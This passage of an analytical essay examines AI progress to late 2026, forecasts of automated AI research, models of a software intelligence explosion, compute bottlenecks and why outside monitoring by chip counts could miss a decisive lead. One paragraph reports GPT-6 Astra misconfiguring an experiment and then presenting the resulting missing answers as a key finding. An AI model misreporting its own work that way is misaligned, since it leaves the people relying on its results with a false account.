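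OpenAI's models got those scores on a setup adapted for them. According to MindStudio, a software company, the adaptation preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, which may be closer to ordinary use but makes comparison with older models unfair. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Even without the adaptation, scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, which is extraordinary. ARC Prize called the September result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

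AI improved just as quickly at mathematics. According to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Open problems are a better test, because nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

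Scores on any one benchmark will soon stop rising, because no model can score more than 100%. Nearly every benchmark therefore has its own S-curve, and a plateau near the maximum score is not evidence either way about AI's ceiling. Progress is also uneven between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

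### Open-ended work

A computer can check the answers to most of these tests. Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest progress on such tasks, because developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. If there is a ceiling near today's level, it is most likely to be in work that takes judgement to grade.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

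A competent researcher would catch some of the failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer had made a simple one.

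Six newer models took the test in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

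Epoch's results are good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how much of a job AI can take over, but much weaker evidence for a ceiling. The best average rose from 65% to 82% within a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. If tasks are removed once AI masters them, the results will keep showing failures on the remaining tasks even as AI improves. The exact percentages don't mean very much, because the 11 tasks came from a single organisation whose own staff set the standard.

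The Remote Labor Index provides results over a longer period. It measures how often human judges find that an AI agent completed a real freelance project as well as a paid professional did. At first the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about double the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rise came from the newer models' better supporting software. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such projects are fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

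New tests keep appearing on which AI does badly. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scored only 12%. People who design benchmarks for frontier models choose tasks that those models can't do yet, so we should expect low first scores whether or not there is a ceiling. If progress plateaued, scores would stay low from one generation of models to the next. Scores on the Remote Labor Index started at 2.5% and then rose quickly.

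### How forecasters changed their minds

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts but still far too low. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he predicted a pace between it and the older, slower trend.

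Forecasts about the wider economy held up best. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he sees none. Commercial adoption, however, has been faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the largest revision. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, a figure they raised to 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier. Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines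 Update* that they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason for the change in forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance. But METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3 and AI accounts for the same share, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.2. A change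 this large should not depend so heavily on one rough estimate for one company, although simpler extrapolations in the same update also gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind in the same week. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this largely on progress in mathematics. That inference is weaker than it looks, because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check and Epoch's results suggest that AI is not progressing as fast in other kinds of research.

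The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take longer. In a debate Patel published in late November, he gave a median date of 2040 for it, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In his median case, AI still becomes able to do all human work, but a government planning for a DSA would have more time.

### How high a ceiling the data can rule out

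Claims made in November 2024 and in late 2025 that AI had reached its limit were wrong, because models have since done things that those limits would have ruled out. A later slowdown would not make those claims correct.

The same data provide much less evidence about a higher ceiling. Suppose measurements were precise enough to show that growth in the time horizon had lost no more than 10% of its original speed. By the formula for the S-curve, the horizon would then be at most a tenth of its ceiling. But with the horizon doubling every four months, it could go from a tenth of its ceiling to the bend in the curve in about eleven months. Even this weak conclusion requires more precise measurements than anyone has. Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at the same METR results and chose doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, a difference of more than 10%.

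Progress can also stop without slowing gradually first, for example if investors lose confidence. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and only then reach a plateau. They compare a stall in AI progress to the history of passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. A chart of speeds up to the late 1950s would have given little reason to expect this, but an engineer who knew how sharply drag rises near the speed of sound could have predicted it.

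The equivalent knowledge for AI would cover the supply of electricity and chips, the cost of further training, and whether rewarding checkable answers can teach judgement in work that is hard to check. A limit in any of these could still stop AI before it does most AI research, and the argument for a DSA would then fail at its first condition. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there is little room left for such a limit, though Epoch's results leave rather more.

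## How could AI improve itself through software alone?

Even if AI learns to do AI research, a DSA still depends on progress accelerating afterwards. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not certain, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The AI systems doing the research could get better every month and still progress more and more slowly.

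Good's argument covers both better chips and better programs. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better program almost at once. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better software alone, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including the training algorithms, the data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the tools and prompts developers build around a finished model.

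### From automated research to a feedback loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain how the loop would start in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained an AI can afterwards run many copies. In March 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that these chips could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and they expected many millions within a few years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI took about as much compute to run as today's systems, one leading company's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies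 now employ thousands.

The first AIs able to do research may be very expensive to run. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. That limit would probably not last long, because the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly.

The AI researchers then look for better software. When they find a way to halve the computing each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Other discoveries make each copy think faster or more cleverly.

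AI research may be easier to automate than most work. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt points out that someone trying to halve a model's training time can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Companies can therefore give an AI many small research problems, such as training a tiny model faster, and automatically reward it for success. Patel, the interviewer, doubts that this would teach AI to discover something like scaling laws, the formulas that predict how models improve with more compute. Greenblatt thinks such ideas are shallow compared with the deepest mathematics, and that AI mainly lacks good judgement about the details of experiments. When Epoch tested models on its own work, they tended to settle for their first attempts, which fits Greenblatt's diagnosis fairly well.

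Companies have already automated part of this work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes promising results in coding and other domains, but says the effect on the efficiency of frontier AI research remains unclear.

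### The feedback model

Let $S$ be the level of software and $R$ the total research effort so far. In suitable units, the simplest version of Forethought's model is

$$S = R^{\,r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S$$

The number $r$ is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The second equation applies once AI does all the research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as good then produces twice as much research per month. Software also counts as having doubled if a more capable model speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would.

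For $S$ to double, $R$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. The next doubling requires the same proportional growth, but from a starting point that is already $2^{1/r}$ times as high, so it takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled its output. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Progress therefore accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

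Suppose $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes four months. Each doubling then takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes 2.8 months and the third takes two. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take about 13 months, and the tenth takes five days. If $r$ is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first two take a year and all ten take 341 years.

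If $r$ stays at 2, the equations also imply infinitely good software within fourteen months. That can't happen, so $r$ must fall at some point, and the size of the explosion depends on when it does.

Progress could be fast for a while even with $r$ below 1. In Forethought's example, where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software gets about 30 times better in a little under a year. That is very roughly as fast as the best AI was already improving from software, better chips and higher spending combined, but the gains would start from AI that could do all AI research.

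Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, which also applies while people still do some of the work. With human labour and compute held fixed, progress accelerates if making existing algorithms 1% more efficient raises the rate of new algorithmic improvements by more than 1%. In the simple model above, the rate rises by $2 - 1/r$ per cent, which is more than 1% exactly when $r$ is greater than 1.

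Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how close AI is to this point. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9% more productive, and that figure seems to be rising. AI can therefore already be speeding up research a good deal without having started a self-sustaining loop.

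### Estimates of $r$

Nobody can yet measure $r$ for fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. If a field's research effort doubles once while the efficiency of its algorithms doubles 1.4 times, $r$ is 1.4. Forethought's first paper collects such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Relevance to modern AI |
|---|---|---|
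| Computer vision | 1.4 | Uses deep learning, and measures the compute needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Uses deep learning, but measures data instead of compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Rarely uses deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 | Rarely uses deep learning |
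| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Guesses research effort from numbers of jobs and degrees |

The computer vision estimate is the most useful, but it is still very uncertain. Epoch measured research effort by counting the researchers who wrote relevant papers, and its range for $r$, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues cite newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else held AI back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

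These figures describe people whose supply of chips kept growing, so they need adjusting for AI researchers on fixed hardware. Davidson and a co-author, Houlden, do this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with the 1.4 from computer vision and change it five times:

1. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training produces cleverer models as well as cheaper ones.
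2. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
3. They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware.
5. They lower it to 1.2, because many of the remaining easy improvements will be gone by the time AI automates research.

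Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that $r$ is above 1 at the start. This is a weak basis for predicting whether progress would accelerate or slow down. The doubling in the first step, for example, is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial probability that $r$ is above 1 in vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but it also describes the data as weak and the models as badly specified, and recommends targeted experiments.

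### How far software could improve

Any fixed stock of hardware limits how good software can get. No program will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist, for example. This limit is the capability ceiling in the model, and $r$ must fall to zero as software approaches it. More chips would raise the ceiling, but a software-only loop cannot go past it.

Forethought estimates how far away the limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain may perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person takes about $10^9$ seconds, or 30 years, to become a working expert, for a total of $10^{24}$ operations. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will need $10^{28}$ operations of training, ten thousand times as many. Both totals are uncertain, so Forethought puts the possible gain from matching human learning at between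 two and six orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 to a million.

They then consider how much better than a human brain a learning system could be.

| Why human learning is inefficient | Possible gain from fixing it |
|---|---|
| A lifetime provides too little data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Most of what experts learn has nothing to do with their work | 3 to 10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3 to 300 times |
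| The brain's algorithms have to work in living tissue | 3 to 100 times |
| Nobody has all the genes that help with learning | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution missed better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| People share what they know slowly, through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains total four to fourteen orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to ten because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of six to sixteen. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so they treat this total as six to sixteen years of AI progress at the recent rate.

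Most of the factors in the table are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The total is also far larger than past progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2 on its original training task fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or a little under three orders of magnitude. The smallest total Davidson and Houlden consider, a further improvement of six orders of magnitude, would be more than a thousand times larger.

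Their estimate also concerns how efficiently AI can learn, not what it can learn to do. They assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI's abilities as much as it has in recent years. If Bengio was right that intelligence hits a wall of complexity, this assumption would fail, and AI could reach a capability ceiling long before software reached its efficiency limit. If the assumption holds, even six years of progress is a lot. Patel compares it to the jump from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Mythos, but starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers.

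Even a distant limit can slow the loop early. Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls by the same amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of those doublings. With the limit eleven orders of magnitude away, progress would stop accelerating after less than two, although software would keep improving for much longer. They made this assumption for simplicity and say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is nearly as good as it can get, or collapse long before.

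### How fast and how large

In Forethought's second paper, Davidson and Houlden combine $r$ and the distance to the limit with an initial speed-up, the jump in the pace of software progress when AI takes over research. They imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but progress would speed up by less than that because the AIs would share the same chips for experiments and partly duplicate each other's work. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers' answers implied that software progress would be about ten times faster. Other methods gave speed-ups of 5 to 28 times for AI of roughly this ability. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

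They also correct the simple model for duplicated work and the shortage of compute for experiments. A doubling of the AI workforce now raises the pace of research by a factor of only $2^p$, where $p$ is about 0.3, and the ratio between successive doubling times becomes

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

This makes both acceleration and slowdown much more gradual. If $r$ is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 26 months instead of 13. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

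Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range and holding compute fixed. They found about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months or less were about 40% and 10%. "Years of progress" means total progress at the recent rate, from compute and software together. Three years was the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

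The one-year figures depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software has supplied about half of recent progress, so making three years of total progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires twenty times. Davidson and Houlden's weighting of the range from 2 to 32 implies a 60% chance that the initial speed-up exceeds six and a 17% chance that it exceeds twenty. A loop that neither accelerated nor slowed down would therefore produce almost the same one-year forecast. Expecting an initial speed-up of only threefold is a much better reason to reject that forecast than thinking $r$ is slightly below 1.

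Acceleration matters much more for the most extreme outcomes. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 20%, half the simulations' estimate, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible.

In another version of the model, AI takes over research gradually and speeds it up along the way, which is closer to what is happening now. The chance of more than three years' progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of more than ten years' progress rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden suspect the rise is because they also used more optimistic values for $r$ and the distance to the limit.

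To give a sense of scale, Forethought uses Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress, would do. A company might go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million far more capable AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Forethought calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

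### What other researchers expect

Most published probabilities assume that AI has already automated AI research. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson gave a 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion on that assumption, with hardware fixed and no deliberate slowdown. They were reluctant to publish a number in case readers relied on it too much. Early that year, Greenblatt gave a roughly 50% chance that a software-only explosion was feasible, counting only one that yields at least about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. In the 2026 interview, his median forecast was four or five years of total AI progress in a single year once AI roughly matches the top human experts in AI research. This is close to Forethought's forecast, though perhaps a little faster.

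Greenblatt has changed his mind more about when the loop could start. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. His median date in the later interview was 2030 or 2031. He expected AI to outperform people at every job by about 2033, but if he saw full automation happen, he thought this would probably follow within a year.

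Multiplying Greenblatt's 30% by his earlier 50% gives about a 15% chance that a large software intelligence explosion begins by the end of 2028. Erdil gives a similar estimate, 20% for an explosion before 2029, although he expects full automation much later than Greenblatt does. Despite their very different median forecasts, both seem to consider an early explosion unlikely but far from negligible.

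Researchers disagree more about how long a software intelligence explosion would last. Forethought reports that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that it would continue for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists Chollet among the critics who think that diminishing returns or other basic constraints rule out a rapid rise to AI beyond human understanding and control. Bostrom, by contrast, considered it plausible in 2014 that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

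Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they give no overall probability. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea now has support well beyond the small group that developed it. But they also include Eth and Davidson, and the paper relies on the same kind of model as Forethought's work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Forethought's results.

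### Why rivals might not notice

A software intelligence explosion could take place entirely inside existing data centres. After ten doublings of software efficiency, the same chips would do about a thousand times as much research with about the same amount of electricity. A country that tried to dominate through hardware would have to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. These take years to build, and foreign governments can see many of them from satellites.

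Rivals could not rely on new products to reveal a developer's progress, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders knowing, and that current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI's use in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. Many proposals for monitoring AI depend on counting chips, but Forethought points out that these counts would quickly become a poor guide to what the leading developers could do.

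Only an organisation with a great many chips could start the loop, so a foreign government would know which few companies to watch. It would have much more trouble finding out whether one of them had automated its research and how fast its software was improving. If that took a year, Forethought's forecast implies that the company would probably have made more than three years' worth of progress by then. That could be enough to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

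Even the company might not know whether progress was accelerating. With $r$ at 1.2 and the gentler formula, if the first doubling took 30 days, the second would take 29, a difference too small for any measurement of software progress to detect. After ten doublings, when software was already a thousand times better, a doubling would still take about three weeks.

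## What could stop software-only improvement?

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share one company's chips. They would learn which ideas work mainly by running experiments, and the compute for those experiments would not grow. Many sceptics think this shortage would stop progress from accelerating, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how well they thought. Others doubt that the most valuable improvements would work without bigger training runs, or that AI could get the training data it needs.

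### Compute for experiments

Tom Davidson considers the shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he states it with a formula that economists use to describe how labour and capital combine. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour, $K$ the compute for experiments and $Y$ the pace of software progress, each equal to 1 today. Then

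$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight $\alpha$, which Davidson sets to 0.5, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The number $\rho$ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is roughly the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

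Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

$$Y_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is −0.2, software can never improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today. There is no maximum if $\rho$ is 0, which makes the formula $Y = \sqrt{KL}$, or if $\rho$ is positive. The table gives the pace of progress for different increases in research labour.

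| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If $\rho$ is −0.5, no number of AI researchers can reach the sixfold pace that would fit three years of AI progress into one. If $\rho$ is −0.2, reaching that pace takes a hundred times as much labour. With the same $\rho$, fitting ten years of progress into one requires a twentyfold pace, which takes about a hundred thousand times as much labour.

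Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed-up of about six times. Estimates of $\rho$ from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between about 2 and 100 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow once research was running near its maximum speed.

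Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

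Estimates of $\rho$ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute that an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that the chips can support only a fixed number of these. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the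 bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

Davidson also finds the low speed limits implausible in themselves. He talked to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as stopping bad experiments early and optimising every piece of code. After these conversations, he doubts that the maximum is below 10 and has some doubts about anything below 30. This is an informed guess about a situation nobody has seen, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Forethought's earlier report used 0, which he now thinks is a bit too high.

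He argues that the choice between $\rho = -0.2$ and $\rho = 0$ makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by his own formula, a thousandfold increase already makes progress 10 times as fast if $\rho = -0.2$ and 32 times as fast if $\rho = 0$. Surveys of researchers can't settle which value is right. Five researchers expected roughly tenfold faster progress from 900 times as much labour. Their answer fits $\rho = -0.2$ with equal weights, which limits how fast progress can get, but it fits $\rho = 0$ just as well if labour has a weight of one third, which sets no limit.

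### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all. If companies minimise their costs, research compute $K$, staff $H$, the wage $w$ and the price of compute $r_c$ should satisfy

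$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r_c} + \text{constant}$$

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, then compute must be a good substitute for labour, and the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is high. Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Any value above 1 means that the two inputs are substitutes and that a fixed supply of compute puts no limit on the pace of research.

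A second version assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments. A company can run fewer of these as its largest models grow, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

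The two versions disagree because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell, and companies shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if it could replace staff. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

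In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is plausible if $\sigma$ is above 1, because it then depends only on whether the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one proportionally easier. If discoveries did that, human researchers would set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

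If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, there is no speed limit, but the shortage of compute still raises the threshold that $r$, which describes how much software improves when research effort doubles, must exceed. The threshold becomes 1 divided by labour's weight, so if labour had a weight of one third, $r$ would have to exceed 3.

The estimate of −0.10 is weaker than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute is a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the ratio of experiments to staff can change only when a company hires or loses people. The staff figures also include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu argue for the second version by noting that if the first were right, accounting for the size of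 training runs should not have changed its result.

The paper is more useful for identifying the disagreement than for its numbers. The compute objection is strong if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models and weak if they can learn from small ones. Extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size does not remove the bottleneck by itself, because it gives a company a thousandfold gain only once. AI researchers would also have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or the company would have to stop making its largest models bigger.

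### Improvements that need bigger training runs

Some algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by the same proportion in every training run, while others save more as the run gets larger. In experiments discussed by Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small run of $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If the trend held up to $10^{23}$ operations, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

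Most of that gain came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with the amount of data. A company that adopted both changes and then kept enlarging its training runs would seem to make rapid software progress for years without inventing anything else, but that progress would stop if its hardware were fixed.

This weakens Davidson's most important reply. Algorithmic progress did continue while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, but training runs were also growing enormously, and much of the progress may have come from using old inventions at a larger scale. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment of $r$ for fixed hardware accounts for new discoveries that would be missed, but it doesn't obviously cover old inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

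Epoch also describes an error in the opposite direction. Estimates of $r$ for language models have assumed that software cuts the compute needed for training about threefold a year. Epoch's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Tenfold progress is about twice as many doublings as threefold progress, so this correction would roughly double $r$.

The other correction could cancel it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved half as fast if training runs had stayed the same size. That would halve $r$, and Forethought concedes that it "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, if $r$ fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling of software would take about 15% longer than the one before. AI could still improve quickly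 for a while, but progress would keep slowing.

The net effect is unclear partly because the experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with between $10^{13}$ and $10^{18}$ operations, so the figure for $10^{23}$ extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. Scale also can't explain all of AI's improvement. Epoch notes that AI improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely cause.

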